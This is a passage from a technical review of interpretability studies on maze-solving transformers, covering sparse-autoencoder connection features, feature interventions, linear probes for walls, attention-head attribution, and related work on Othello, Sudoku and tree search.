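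This explanation is plausible but far from established. The earlier probes read the whole maze from a single token, so the edits may have failed because they were made in the wrong place. Nobody has shown that the earlier models had a two-part code, either. A more direct test would be to edit Stan and Terry along a probe's direction. Terry has one direction per connection, so the edit should work in Terry and fail in Stan.

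Probes sometimes work, as Nanda's edits to the Othello board showed. But *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, which compares SAEs with linear probes on a transformer trained on Othello, concludes that SAEs separate features more robustly, while linear probes mainly detect whatever is useful for classification.

### Comparing the features with what the heads write

The connectivity heads and the SAE features came from separate analyses, so Spies and colleagues checked whether they matched. The first check used v, the estimated vector that Stan's three connectivity heads write for a connection. Spies and colleagues compared v with the SAE's version of the same connection,

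e = s − 0.6 g

where s is the direction of the connection-specific feature and g is the direction of the generic one. The cosine similarity between v and e was high when both referred to the same connection. Without the correction for g, the match was much poorer.

The researchers chose the value −0.6 because it gave the best match, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. But they used the same value for every connection, so this choice can't explain why each connection matches its own feature and not the others. The minus sign suggests that the specific features' directions include something common to all semicolons that is missing from v. This may be the semicolon's own embedding, since the estimate of v leaves it out.

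The heads and the features could be linked even if their cosine similarity were low, because the SAE's direction can differ somewhat from the one the heads write, and the first layer's MLP may change the vector before the SAE receives it. For the second check, Spies and colleagues therefore patched the heads. While the model ran, they replaced one head's output at the semicolon of a given connection with its average output in mazes without that connection, and measured how much the connection's features changed. They repeated this over 500 examples.

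In the example maze, the semicolon at position 32 closes (1,2) ↔ (1,1), and L0H3 normally copies the even cell (1,1) there. Replacing L0H3's output with the average output removes most of what the vector contained about (1,1), which should weaken the feature for this connection. Across the lattice, the effects on Stan's features showed the same division of the maze between heads as the heads' weights and attention. Each head's effects are scaled so that its largest is 100%, so they show which connections a head contributes to but not which head matters most.

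In Terry, patching had noticeable effects but no clear pattern. Spies and colleagues find it harder to say what each head contributes to a connection feature in Terry than in Stan, even though Terry's features are cleaner. These features must still come from the four heads, since Terry's semicolons are identical before the first layer, but each head's role remains unknown.

### Switching a connection on

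These checks show how the features form but not whether the later layers use them. For that, Spies and colleagues switched features on and off and let the models find a path. To add the connection between (0,0) and (1,0) to the example maze, they would:

1. Run the model on the usual prompt, with its eight connections, as far as the end of the first layer.
2. Encode the vectors at the semicolons with the SAE.
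3. Set the feature for (0,0) and (1,0) to the highest value that it reached in a small set of mazes, at all eight semicolons, and leave every other feature alone.
4. Decode the result, put it back into the residual stream and let the remaining layers produce a path.

A model that relies on the feature should then take one step instead of five. The tokens still describe a maze with a wall between the two cells, so any change in the path must come from the edited vectors. As a control, the researchers also inserted the reconstruction without changing any feature, and the models behaved as usual. In their example, the model Terry changed its path to use a passage between (1,2) and (1,3) after they switched on feature 250.

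A connection that isn't in the prompt's list has no semicolon of its own, so its feature has to be added at the semicolons of other connections. The later layers seem to respond to how active a feature is, not just whether it is active. When Spies and colleagues set every added feature to 10 instead of its own observed maximum, the interventions were mostly less effective. The maximum for the connection between (4,4) and (4,5) is 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 is more than twice the normal peak in Terry but below it in Stan.

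Spies and colleagues ran 200 examples for each connection feature and scored only those that the model had solved before the edit. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases. This rate is far from reliable, but it would be hard to explain if the features had no influence on the path, because the edit has to change the path in one particular way. In Terry, additions also tended to work better than removals.

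### Switching a connection off

Testing removals requires a different kind of prompt. In a loop-free maze, removing a connection on the only path to the target makes the target unreachable, so there is no correct answer to compare with. Removing any other connection doesn't change the path. A useful test needs a maze with one extra connection that creates a shortcut, so that the model takes the shortcut at first and has to take the longer route once the connection is removed.

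| | Adding (0,0) ↔ (1,0) | Removing (0,0) ↔ (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the prompt | 8 | 9 |
| Position of path-start | 40 | 44 |
| Correct path before the edit | 1 route, 5 steps | shortcut, 1 step |
| Edit | feature at its maximum at all 8 semicolons | feature at zero at all 9 semicolons |
| Path if the edit works | 1 step | 5 steps |

All the removals failed in Stan. Spies and colleagues explain that Stan can't handle prompts with more connections than its training prompts had, so it already fails on the prompt with the extra connection before any feature is switched off. They score only examples that the model first solves correctly, and none of these qualify. Stan's failed removals therefore can't count as evidence that features are hard to switch off.

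Spies and colleagues claim that features are generally easier to activate than to suppress. Without Stan's removals, this claim depends on Terry alone. They interpret the difference as a sign that the transformer relies more on the presence of connectivity cues than on their absence. But if Terry relied only on the presence of a cue, removing the cue should work very well. Their interpretation can explain the failed removals only if some trace of the connection survives the edit.

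### Other reasons for the difference

The model may well keep other copies of the connection. The edit changes only the semicolons and leaves the tokens for the two cells in the prompt. In the example, the second cell of an entry comes two positions after the first, so a first-layer head could also combine the two at the second cell's position. A second-layer head could gather the cells again. If later layers can use any one of these copies, adding one is enough to open a passage, but closing a passage requires removing them all. Spies and colleagues don't test this hypothesis. One test would be to edit the semicolon and the two cells together and see whether removals become more reliable.

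Another possibility is that removing the feature leaves part of the connection's representation at the semicolon itself. Spies and colleagues noticed that many features are active along with a given connection. Some of them might contain a weaker record of the connection's cells, which would remain after a single feature is set to zero.

The two edits also change very different numbers of semicolons. A connection normally has one semicolon, but adding one puts its feature at full strength at every semicolon in the list, which makes eight copies in the example and would make 35 in a full 6×6 maze. Removing a connection changes only one semicolon in practice, because the feature is almost always exactly zero at the others. Additions might succeed more often because later heads can read the new connection at so many positions. Adding the feature at one randomly chosen semicolon would give a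 fairer comparison.

Finally, the paths may not be equally difficult. A successful addition usually shortens the path, while a successful removal requires a detour. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete 95% of one-step paths but only 77% of five-step paths. The added step also fits what the model learned about the lattice, where (0,0) and (1,0) are neighbours and moving between them brings it closer to the target. Comparing additions and removals whose correct paths are equally long would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

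These explanations are compatible, and all of them could contribute to Terry's results. The experiments show that a model can act on a connection that exists only in its vectors. They are much weaker evidence that transformers in general treat open passages and walls differently.

### Longer prompts and extra connections

Stan's poor performance with an extra connection is part of a wider problem with prompt length, since no model with learned positional embeddings solved any of the full 7×7 mazes.

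In a maze with n connections, path-start is at position 4n + 8, which is 104 for a full 5×5 maze and 200 for a full 7×7 maze. A full 6×6 maze, which is larger than any of the sparse mazes in training, has at most 35 connections and a path of at most 36 cells, so its sequence ends by position 185. Stan's table has vectors for 512 positions, but no training maze could have reached position 200, so on a full 7×7 maze Stan has to begin its path from a position whose vector it never learned to use.

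Rotary positions have no such table, but they don't guarantee success, because longer prompts still create distances that didn't occur in training, for example between path-start and the first connection. A poster by Spies reports that later models with relative positions, which also depend on the distance between tokens, generalise much better to longer and shorter mazes than the earlier ones.

The SAEs may have a similar weakness. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs* examines an SAE trained on a model with learned positions and then applied to longer texts than those it was trained on. The SAE can't reconstruct position vectors that were absent from its training data, and these vectors also interfere with features it had learned properly. The same study finds that SAEs for Pythia, a family of language models with rotary positions, don't seem to have this problem. So even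 if Stan had worked on the longer prompts, its SAE might not have separated their connections cleanly enough for a removal to work.

Adding a connection by switching on its feature avoids these problems. Writing (0,0) ↔ (1,0) into the example prompt makes it four tokens longer and moves path-start from position 40 to 44. Switching on the feature adds the same connection without moving any tokens. Stan then has nine connections to work with, although the prompt lists only eight. It still succeeds 35% of the time, so its later layers can handle an additional connection in at least some cases. Spies and colleagues conclude that Stan's maze-solving can at least partly generalise once the connections are separated from their positions in the prompt.

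The result is surprising because the edit creates vectors and a maze that would never have occurred in Stan's training. A semicolon normally represents one connection, but after the edit every semicolon also has the feature for a second one. In a maze where all the cells are joined, any extra connection creates a loop, leaving Stan two possible routes where there was only one.

Still, most trials fail, and each adds only one connection, which isn't the same as solving a 7×7 maze. A simple way to separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of connections would be to repeat an entry already in the list. The maze and its path would stay the same, but path-start would move by four positions. If Stan also failed on those prompts, its positions would almost certainly be the cause. If it solved them, the number of distinct connections would be the more likely cause.

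### Follow-up work

Spies and colleagues first released these results in December 2024, revised them in March 2025, and presented them as a poster at a workshop on world models at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They intervened on only one chosen model for each way of encoding position, and no independent group seems to have repeated the interventions so far.

The closest follow-up, *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), cites the maze interventions but studies commercial language models only by prompting them. It uses maze-dataset to make mazes with loops and presents each one either as a connection list or as a grid of characters. When told to reason step by step, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes given as lists but only 34% of those given as grids. Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved almost none of the mazes given as lists without such instructions,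 but 78% with them.

Li and colleagues conclude that language models don't develop robust spatial world models. Their results show that the models' performance depends heavily on how a maze is written. But we can't tell from a wrong path alone whether a model lacks a map altogether or just can't build or use one under those conditions. For example, Stan fails when the prompt includes an extra connection, yet it can sometimes follow the same kind of connection when researchers write that connection directly into its vectors.

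## Reading the whole maze from one token

Each semicolon holds one of the maze's connections. The end of the prompt is the first place where a model can combine all the connections with the origin and the target. Ivanitskiy and colleagues looked for a full map there in hallway and jirpy, using linear probes to read the walls around every cell from a single vector. In jirpy, the probes recovered most of the maze.

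### A probe for every side of every cell

Each cell has four sides, and each side is either open or a wall. For every layer, cell and direction, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained one probe p on the residual-stream vectors R at the path-start token from many mazes. The probe predicts a wall when R · p is above 0.5. A 6×6 lattice has 36 × 4 = 144 sides, so jirpy's twelve layers need 1,728 probes.

They chose path-start because it is the last token of the prompt. The next token is always the origin, which a model can copy from the prompt without using any information about walls. Jirpy predicts this token correctly every time on new 6×6 depth-first mazes. If the path-start vector contains a map, this prediction doesn't require it. Later positions might use the map to predict the steps of the path. The map could also be a side effect. A layer applies the same weights at every position, so heads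 that collect connections for later steps may also collect them at path-start, even if nothing uses them there.

The probes also overlap. The wall between (0,0) and (1,0) is the bottom side of one cell and the top side of the other, so it has two probes. Both are trained on the same vectors and correct answers, so they should come out almost identical. The 144 probes at each layer therefore test only 60 separate facts about the maze, plus 24 outer walls that never change.

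### The map in jirpy

Jirpy's probes work best at layer 2, where their accuracy averages above 90% over all cells and directions in 15,000 mazes. Their accuracy declines in later layers. Among the other models whose probes exceeded 90% accuracy, four in five did best at layer 2 and the rest at layer 3. Ivanitskiy and colleagues redrew four randomly chosen mazes from jirpy's layer-2 vectors, marking any walls that the probes had missed or added.

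Each layer has its own probes, so a change in the directions that store the map wouldn't by itself explain the decline after layer 2. More likely, later layers add other information that makes the walls harder to separate, or they remove information no longer needed at that position. The last layers have to turn the vector at path-start into a prediction of the origin, and the walls don't help with that.

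Hallway has no clear linear map at any layer. On a poster about the same experiments, Ivanitskiy and colleagues conclude that world models don't form in transformers that only need to follow paths. This is a reasonable guess, since a corridor has no branches to choose between. But hallway also has half as many layers as jirpy, half the width and about an eighth of the parameters, and its training covered the whole sequence instead of only the path. We can't tell from two models which of these differences matters. Width alone is an unlikely cause, because 128 dimensions are plenty for 60 yes-or-no values. Training a model of jirpy's size on forkless mazes would be a better test.

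### What the probes have to beat

An accuracy of 90% sounds close to perfect, but a set of probes can score well without any information about the particular maze. The outer walls are always there. The inner sides are open more often than not, since a loop-free 6×6 maze has 35 connections and 25 inner walls, each of which counts twice:

| | Sides | Open | Walls | Fixed guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
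| Outer edge | 24 | 0 | 24 | always a wall | 24 |
| Inner sides | 120 | 70 | 50 | always open | 70 |
| Total | 144 | 70 | 74 | | 94 (65%) |

So the probes have to beat at least 65%. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the outer walls inflate the results at the edges, where a quarter of an edge cell's probes and half of a corner cell's can score 100% by always predicting a wall. They don't report how well a fixed guess would score for comparison.

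If all the errors fall on inner sides, an overall accuracy of 90% means that the probes get 88% of the inner sides right, a large improvement on the fixed guess's 58%. The probes are meant to read the whole maze, but at this accuracy they would still get about seven of the sixty pairs of neighbouring cells wrong in a typical maze.

The baseline also depends on which mazes are in the test. Jirpy's training mazes were sparse and varied in size. A loop-free maze that covers only 20 of the 36 cells has 19 connections, which leaves 106 of the 144 sides as walls. Always guessing "wall" would score 74% on that maze, so an accuracy of 80% would be only a small improvement.

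There is a harder baseline too. Suppose a head at path-start attends equally to all eight semicolons in the example maze. If each connection k has a direction dₖ of its own, the head produces

R = u + ⅛ (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₈)

where u is whatever all path-start vectors have in common. When the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, R · dₖ is ⅛ if connection k is in the list and 0 if it isn't. A probe can subtract eight times this value from a constant 1, which it gets from u. The result is 0 for an opening and 1 for a wall, with the threshold of 0.5 exactly halfway between. One round of averaging would be enough to make the whole maze readable.

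But suppose instead that each semicolon holds only the sum of two cell vectors, c(1,2) + c(1,1) and so on. The same average is now

R = u + ⅛ [3c(1,2) + 2c(0,1) + 2c(0,2) + 2c(1,0) + 2c(1,1) + 2c(2,0) + c(0,0) + c(2,1) + c(2,2)]

and all that remains is how many connections each cell has. These counts reveal a surprising amount. The cell (1,2) has three neighbours on the lattice and three connections, so all three must be open. Continuing in this way settles eight of the twelve pairs. The last four pairs form the square at the top left, where the counts allow either the true arrangement or one in which (0,0) connects to (1,0) and (0,1) to (1,1). The false arrangement would create a loop.

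A linear probe can't work through that chain of deductions, but it could exploit part of it. Some of jirpy's score might therefore reflect only how often each cell appears in the list, not which cells are connected. Training the same probes on the raw counts would show how much. If the probes do clearly better on jirpy's vectors than on the counts, jirpy's layers must have stored information about each pair of cells that adding the two cells' vectors wouldn't provide.

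Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared layers, models and stages of training, which rules out some simple explanations. Hallway receives the same kind of prompt, and its poor results show that the connection list doesn't automatically produce a readable map. The probes are unlikely to have memorised the answers, since each has only one weight for each of jirpy's 256 dimensions. The study has no comparison with cell counts or with a completely untrained network, and no successful intervention on the map.

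### When the map appears during training

To see when the map forms, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained new probes on copies of both models saved at different points in training. Jirpy's maze-solving improved most sharply during the same periods in which the walls became much easier to read. Hallway never developed a clear map. The early copies of jirpy partly make up for the lack of an untrained network for comparison, because they show that the architecture alone doesn't produce the final accuracy.

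The researchers compare these jumps to grokking, in which a network abruptly gets better at new examples during training, often long after it has learned its training examples. One explanation is that the network first memorises answers and later finds a structured representation that generalises. Jirpy may have skipped the memorising stage. A 6×6 lattice has about 33 trillion loop-free mazes, so a model can't do well on new ones by recalling the five million in its training set. Its jumps could simply be moments when it learned a useful skill.

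Ivanitskiy and colleagues call the timing "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the map plays a causal role. The abstract of the published workshop version, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2024), reports only that the map's formation "coincides with a sharp increase in generalization performance". This caution is right, because both curves could rise together even if nothing used the vector at path-start. For example, if jirpy's first layer learned to gather the two cells of each connection, that could make the walls readable at path-start and, separately, let the heads at each path cell look up its neighbours. Better path-finding might also come first and produce a clearer map as a by-product.

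More frequent measurements could show which curve rises first, but a common cause could still produce that order. A more direct test would be to remove the map from copies of the model saved before and after a jump. If the map caused the improvement, removing it should undo most of the gain.

### Good models without a readable map

Jirpy was the best of a large batch of models with different settings and training times, and it also had the highest probe accuracy. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that some models in the batch solved mazes well without a map that probes could read, but the very best models had one. Models that performed poorly often developed something like a map in later layers, though probe accuracy on these models never exceeded 80%.

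Some models solve mazes well without a map at path-start that a linear probe can read, which is evidence against the claim that a transformer must have one to solve mazes. These models may keep the connections at the semicolons and look them up while generating the path. They may also store the maze at path-start in a form that a linear probe can't read, or use shortcuts that need only part of the maze. The probes can't distinguish these cases.

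The link between maps and the best performance is also hard to interpret. Only two settings, width and training time, seemed to correlate with better performance, and the correlations were too weak for firm conclusions. Both could also raise probe accuracy, because a wider vector gives a probe more numbers to work with and longer training gives a model more time to develop every kind of structure, useful or not. Comparing models of the same width and maze-solving accuracy would separate the map from these influences.

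### When the probe asks the wrong question

A probe can fail because researchers chose the wrong facts to test for. The first researchers to probe a transformer trained on Othello couldn't read the board with linear probes for black, white and empty squares, and concluded that the model's representation wasn't linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* shows that linear probes work if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"). Because the players alternate, the direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so no single linear probe for "black" works on every turn.

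Even a successful probe may not describe how the model organises its information. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* gives a clear example. Its eight-layer transformer learned from the written steps of a Sudoku solver and completes 97.5% of new puzzles correctly. In Sudoku, every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The researchers probed the token that ends the list of clues, which is the counterpart of path-start, and tried three kinds of questions:

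| Question | Probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit already in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

The probes for digits in cells do worst, even though they correspond most closely to how a person would draw the board. The probes for possible digits are perfect, but their directions suggest that the model doesn't keep a list of possible digits for each cell.

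A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. Let r, c and b each be 1 if the digit is absent from the row, column or box, and 0 if it is present. The digit is possible exactly when

r + c + b > 2.5

so a linear probe can get the answer by adding three directions, one for each group. If those directions are perpendicular and equally long, the probes for two cells that share only a row have one of their three parts in common, and their cosine similarity should be ⅓. For two cells that share a row and a box, it should be ⅔, and for cells that share nothing, 0. The researchers measured averages of about 0.33, 0.65 and nearly 0 at layer 6. The model seems to store facts about rows, columns and boxes, from which the probes assemble the facts about cells.

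This also explains why the digits in cells are hard to read. If a row, a column and a box each contain a 5, adding up those three facts can't determine whether the cell where they meet holds a 5, because the cell may be empty and the three groups may contain different 5s.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers paired 300 puzzles with their next states, in which the solver had placed one more digit. They copied the three relevant components from the later state into the earlier one, so that the vector represented the digit as already present in its row, column and box. If the model uses these directions, this should lower the score for placing that digit. At layer 4, the score fell from an average of 16.8 to −7.9, and the model's top choice changed in more than 99% of cases. About 73% of the new top choices were still valid on the original board.

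The size of the fall is good evidence that the directions matter. The change in the top choice is weaker evidence, because the same edit changed it in at least 95% of cases even in the earliest layers, before the stable representation had formed. Testing edits of the same size in random directions would help show how much of the effect is specific to the facts the researchers changed.

Other tests in the Sudoku study support the same account. Replacing the output of a head that specialises in one region with its average raised the scores of illegal placements in that region by 0.9 to 1.7, but slightly lowered them in a comparison region. The researchers also found 91 neurons in the last layer that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. On a board with two such cells, replacing the outputs of one cell's neurons with their averages cut the probability of the correct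 placement by 0.59 and barely affected the other cell's score. These experiments connect information that can be read from the model to its decisions much more closely than the probes in jirpy do.

The threshold can also mislead. When the researchers applied their probes later in the solution, the share of completely correct readings fell towards zero, but the middle-layer probes still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly. The grid had filled up, so nearly every digit was present in nearly every group, and a threshold learned on emptier grids no longer worked. A maze probe with a threshold of 0.5 could fail in the same way at a later token or on much denser mazes, even though the model still represented the map.

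The Sudoku study contrasts its result with earlier work on Othello, chess and mazes, where it says the unit of representation is a single cell. This contrast is less clear for mazes, because Ivanitskiy and colleagues probed only for the sides of cells and so could not have detected a different unit.

For instance, jirpy could store an arrow from each cell to the next cell on the way to the target. In the example maze, with the target at (1,0), the arrow from (1,2) would point to (1,1) and the arrow from (2,2) to (1,2). A loop-free maze has exactly one such arrow along each connection. An opening between two cells A and B therefore has the value

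open(A,B) = arrow(A→B) + arrow(B→A)

since one of the two arrows is 1 when the cells are connected and both are 0 when there is a wall. A linear probe for walls would be perfect, although the vector really contained the solution from every cell. A plain map seems more likely at layer 2, because working out the arrows takes several steps of reasoning about the maze. Probes trained to read the arrows could check this. They should fail on a plain map, since the same walls give different arrows for different targets.

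### Readable but unused

Conversely, a fact can be easy to read and still have little effect on the output. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found linear information about the board even in an Othello transformer with one layer and one head, but intervening on that information affected the output more in deeper networks. Equal probe scores on a shallow and a deep model would not reveal this difference.

The evidence that maze models use their representations of the maze comes from feature interventions at the semicolons in Stan and Terry. The whole-maze reading at path-start meets only half of the definition of a world model that Spies and colleagues adopted. It preserves much of the maze's structure, but nobody has shown that jirpy's choice of path depends on it.

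### From the semicolons to path-start

The two sets of findings come from different models. Spies and colleagues found the connectivity heads in Stan and Terry, while the whole-maze reading comes from jirpy, which has twice as many layers and half the width. The findings could fit into one account, in which the first layer gathers each connection at its semicolon and a later layer collects the semicolons at path-start. Jirpy's best reading at layer 2 would fit this account well. But jirpy might instead gather its connections at the second cell of each entry, and Stan and Terry might never assemble a full map at path-start, since the heads at each path cell could look up the semicolons directly.

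Each of jirpy's sixteen heads per layer passes information through only 16 numbers, so carrying sixty separate values side by side would take at least four heads. A search for a single head that copies the map to path-start would therefore probably fail. Stan's heads have 64 numbers each and Terry's have 128, so in those models one head could in principle carry all sixty values.

Newer work has not obviously closed this gap. In their April 2026 review of maze research, Li and colleagues described two interpretability studies: the one that found the single-token map and the one that used sparse autoencoders.

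Terry would be a good model for tracing how connection information gets from the semicolons to the final path, because it has one clean feature for each connection. Researchers could train whole-maze probes on its path-start vectors, then switch on the feature for a false connection at the semicolons and check whether the probes stop detecting the corresponding wall a few layers later. If they did, researchers could block one head at a time at path-start to find which heads carry the connection there. They could then restore the original path-start vector, leaving the semicolons edited, to test whether the path depends on the map assembled at path-start or on the separate connections at the semicolons.

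## From the map to the next step of the path

A model that has a record of which cells are connected still has to use it to choose a path through the maze. At every step it outputs one cell, and at a fork it must choose among several connected cells. Researchers have found attention heads that seem to help a model follow a corridor, but they haven't found the computation that chooses between two branches.

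### Reaching the target through walls

Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested hallway and jirpy on 256 new mazes of each kind. These are their results for 6×6 depth-first mazes, which have forks and are therefore unlike anything in hallway's training data:

| | hallway | jirpy |
|---|---|---|
| Path exactly correct | 24.2% | 82.4% |
| Path crosses no wall | 37.5% | 84.0% |
| Path ends at the target | 94.5% | 99.2% |
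| First step after the origin correct | 67.2% | 86.7% |
| Random step between the endpoints correct | 92.2% | 99.2% |

Both models' paths nearly always end at the target, whether or not they are valid. At least 57% of hallway's paths reach it by crossing a wall. Jirpy's paths do this far less often, but 41 of its 45 failed paths cross a wall.

A model that crosses a wall may still have a record of that wall. The paths in the training data never enter a dead end or turn back, so the model has no example of what to do after taking a wrong branch, but it was trained on millions of paths that end at the target. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show rollouts that run into a dead end and reach the target anyway.

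The example maze can produce this kind of failure if the origin is (1,1) and the target is (0,0). The correct path goes right to (1,2), up to (0,2) and back along the top row. A model that selects cells near the target on the lattice would instead go left to (1,0), which is next to (0,0) but separated from it by a wall. It would then complete the path with an illegal step through the wall, as a result of its earlier mistake of going left.

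Jirpy's training mazes filled at most a 6×6 part of the lattice. On 7×7 depth-first mazes, it still reaches the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its paths avoid walls. Its ability to end at the target evidently generalizes to larger mazes much better than its ability to find a legal route.

Both models are least accurate on the first step. Jirpy gets it wrong in 13.3% of mazes, which would account for about three quarters of its failed paths if both tests used the same mazes. Later steps are easier because the model can rule out the cell it has just left, which leaves only one option in a corridor. When the origin is in the middle of a corridor, two directions are open and the model has no previous cell to rule out.

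A cell in a loop-free 6×6 maze has 1.94 connections on average, so picking an open direction at random would get the first step right a little more than half the time. Hallway's accuracy isn't far above that, but Jirpy's is, so Jirpy must have some way of telling the directions apart. Part of its accuracy could still come from a tendency to pick cells near the target. Testing Jirpy only on mazes where the nearer cell is wrong, as in the example above, would show how much.

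### Measuring what each head contributes

Ivanitskiy and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find the heads involved in choosing the next cell. A transformer computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary by comparing the final residual-stream vector with a vector for that token. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate each head's direct contribution to a token's logit.

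For head h in layer l, the contribution is

C(l,h) = average over (p,c) of [ LayerNorm(R(l,h,p)) · (E(c) − r(c)) ]

Here p is a prompt and c is the correct next token. R(l,h,p) is the head's output at the last position of the prompt, and LayerNorm rescales it as it does in the model. E(c) is the vector for token c, and r(c) is the average vector of all the other tokens. Subtracting r(c) cancels any part of the head's output that raises every token's score equally.

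Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that, as far as they know, using this average isn't common practice. At forks, it can also give a high score to a head that doesn't distinguish the correct branch from the dead end. Suppose the model is at (1,2) in the example maze, on its way to (1,0), and a head raises the scores of both (1,1), on the correct branch, and (2,2), on the dead-end branch, by 3. In a vocabulary of 21 tokens, the head's contribution is 3 − 3/20 = 2.85, close to the 3 it would get for raising only the correct cell. Replacing r(c) with the vector for (2,2) would give zero. A high score under the original formula is therefore good evidence that a head helps pick out plausible cells, but weak evidence that it helps choose among them.

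### Three heads in hallway

The method pointed to several heads in hallway, and the researchers then examined where these heads attend.

L5H3, which is in the last layer, is the one they call an adjacency head. In 200 examples of steps along a path, it attended overwhelmingly to cells one path step away from the current cell. This is different from attending to neighbours on the lattice, as the example maze shows:

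| Current cell | Connected neighbours | Neighbours behind a wall | Options after ruling out the previous cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0), 5 steps away | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | (0,0), (0,2) | (1,1), 3 steps away | (0,2) |
| (0,2) | (0,1), (1,2) | none | (1,2) |
| (1,2) | (0,2), (1,1), (2,2) | none | (1,1), (2,2) |
| (1,1) | (1,2), (1,0) | (0,1) and (2,1), 3 steps away | (1,0) |

The head also gives some attention to more distant cells, but only those an odd number of steps away through the maze, such as three or five. Lattice neighbours have opposite parity, so any path between them has an odd number of steps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore interpret this attention as going to neighbours behind walls. At (1,1), for example, L5H3 would attend mostly to (1,2) and (1,0), and a little to (0,1) and (2,1).

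The cell the path has just left is also one step away, and its token comes directly before the current one. A head that attended only to the previous token would therefore produce a strong peak at distance one. That wouldn't explain L5H3's small amounts of attention to cells behind walls, so L5H3 must do more than this. Separating attention to the previous cell from attention to the cells ahead would show how much of the peak helps with the next step.

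L5H0 attends to earlier mentions of the current cell, mainly the one in the target field. The model could use this to predict where the path ends. In the example, (1,0) is between the two target markers, so the head finds a match there only when the path reaches (1,0). The head contributes nothing to predicting the origin right after path-start, which makes sense because path-start isn't a cell.

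L1H2 attends to the target-end marker whatever the task. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that this helps a later head find the token just before the marker, which is the target. They compare this to an induction head, a well-known pair of heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. Here, the model would copy the token before it instead. The target could then influence which way the model goes at forks and when it stops. This is a hypothesis, and they haven't identified the later head.

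All of this evidence is correlational, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues say. The attribution formula measures a head's direct contribution to the correct token, not what would happen without that head, and it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. This matters most for L1H2, which has four layers after it. The researchers left interventions for future work. A simple one would be to replace L5H3's output with its average and count how many more walls hallway's paths cross.

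Hallway is also the model in which linear probes found no clear map of the maze. The two findings are compatible because an adjacency head needs only the current cell's connections, which a model can look up in the connection list without assembling the whole maze in one vector. But the lookup isn't reliable, since almost half of hallway's paths cross a wall even on forkless mazes.

### When connected neighbours become likely

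For jirpy, Ivanitskiy and colleagues used the tuned lens, a method for translating a model's intermediate vectors into predictions. For each layer l, it learns a linear map L that turns the vector after that layer into an estimate of the final one:

L(R after layer l) ≈ R after the last layer

The model's own output step then converts the estimate into probabilities, which show roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

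The researchers applied the lens to every cell in the paths of 50 rollouts. They compared the total probability of the current cell's connected neighbours with the total for all its neighbours on the lattice. After the first layer, the vectors contained a lot of information about whether the next token would be a cell. After layer 2, connected neighbours gained probability relative to those behind walls, and the later layers gradually increased the difference.

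Layer 2 is also where the probes at path-start decode walls best in jirpy. This timing is consistent with the same early layers making the connections available both at path-start and at the path cells, but it doesn't show that the path cells depend on information from path-start.

The measure also can't detect a choice between branches. At (1,2) in the example, all three lattice neighbours are connected, so the two totals are always equal, even if the model puts all its probability on (1,1). The lens shows jirpy's predictions narrowing to the cells it could move to next. To find out when it selects a branch, researchers could track the probability of the correct branch against that of the wrong one, using only cells at forks.

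### What a fork requires

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, define a useful measure of how hard such a choice is. The lookahead of a problem is

min( length of the path to the goal, length of the longest wrong branch )

because a search can stop as soon as it has either found the goal or exhausted every alternative. At (1,2) in the example, with the target at (1,0), the correct branch is two steps long and the wrong one has a single step. The lookahead is 1, so the model only has to notice that (2,2) is a dead end. With the origin at (1,1) and the target at (0,0), the correct path has four steps and the wrong branch three, so the lookahead is 3.

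A model that generates one cell at a time has to make this choice in a single pass through its layers, so it can't try a branch and come back. The connection list also comes before the target in the prompt, so the vectors in the list can't depend on the target. Any computation that starts from the target has to happen at the target's token or later.

Researchers have identified several ways transformers handle similar problems on trees and graphs. Maze models could be using any of these, a mixture, or something else.

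### Backward chaining from the target

In a tree whose edges all point away from the root, every node except the root has exactly one parent. The easiest way to find the path from the root to a goal is therefore to start at the goal and keep moving to the parent. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their six-layer transformer does this. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees with 16 nodes each.

The first layer stores each edge at the position of its second node and copies the goal to the last position of the prompt. Each later layer can then contain a "deduction head". If the last position holds node B, the head finds the edge from A to B and copies A there. After five of these layers, the model has moved five levels up from the goal.

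The researchers tested this with causal scrubbing, a strict form of intervention. They hypothesized that the head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. If so, swapping that head's output for its output on a different tree should make no difference, as long as both trees have the same node in that position. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

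For goals further away, the model runs the same procedure from several nodes at once. It stores the resulting pieces of path at tokens that are otherwise useless, such as commas, and later joins the pieces that overlap. A linear probe could read these pieces with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing the vectors at those tokens had no effect on paths of up to four steps but a significant effect on paths of more than five.

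As a fallback, heads in the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children, except for leaves (dead ends). At (1,2) in the example maze, this would favour (1,1), which leads on to (1,0), over (2,2), which is a dead end. That choice is correct here, but the rule doesn't use the target, so it would choose the wrong branch if the target were (2,2).

Backward chaining would need some changes to work in a maze, because connections have no direction. The target (1,0) appears in two entries, one with (1,1) and one with (2,0), and neither is marked as leading back to the origin. A deduction head wouldn't know which one to follow. The model would have to spread out from the target in every direction:

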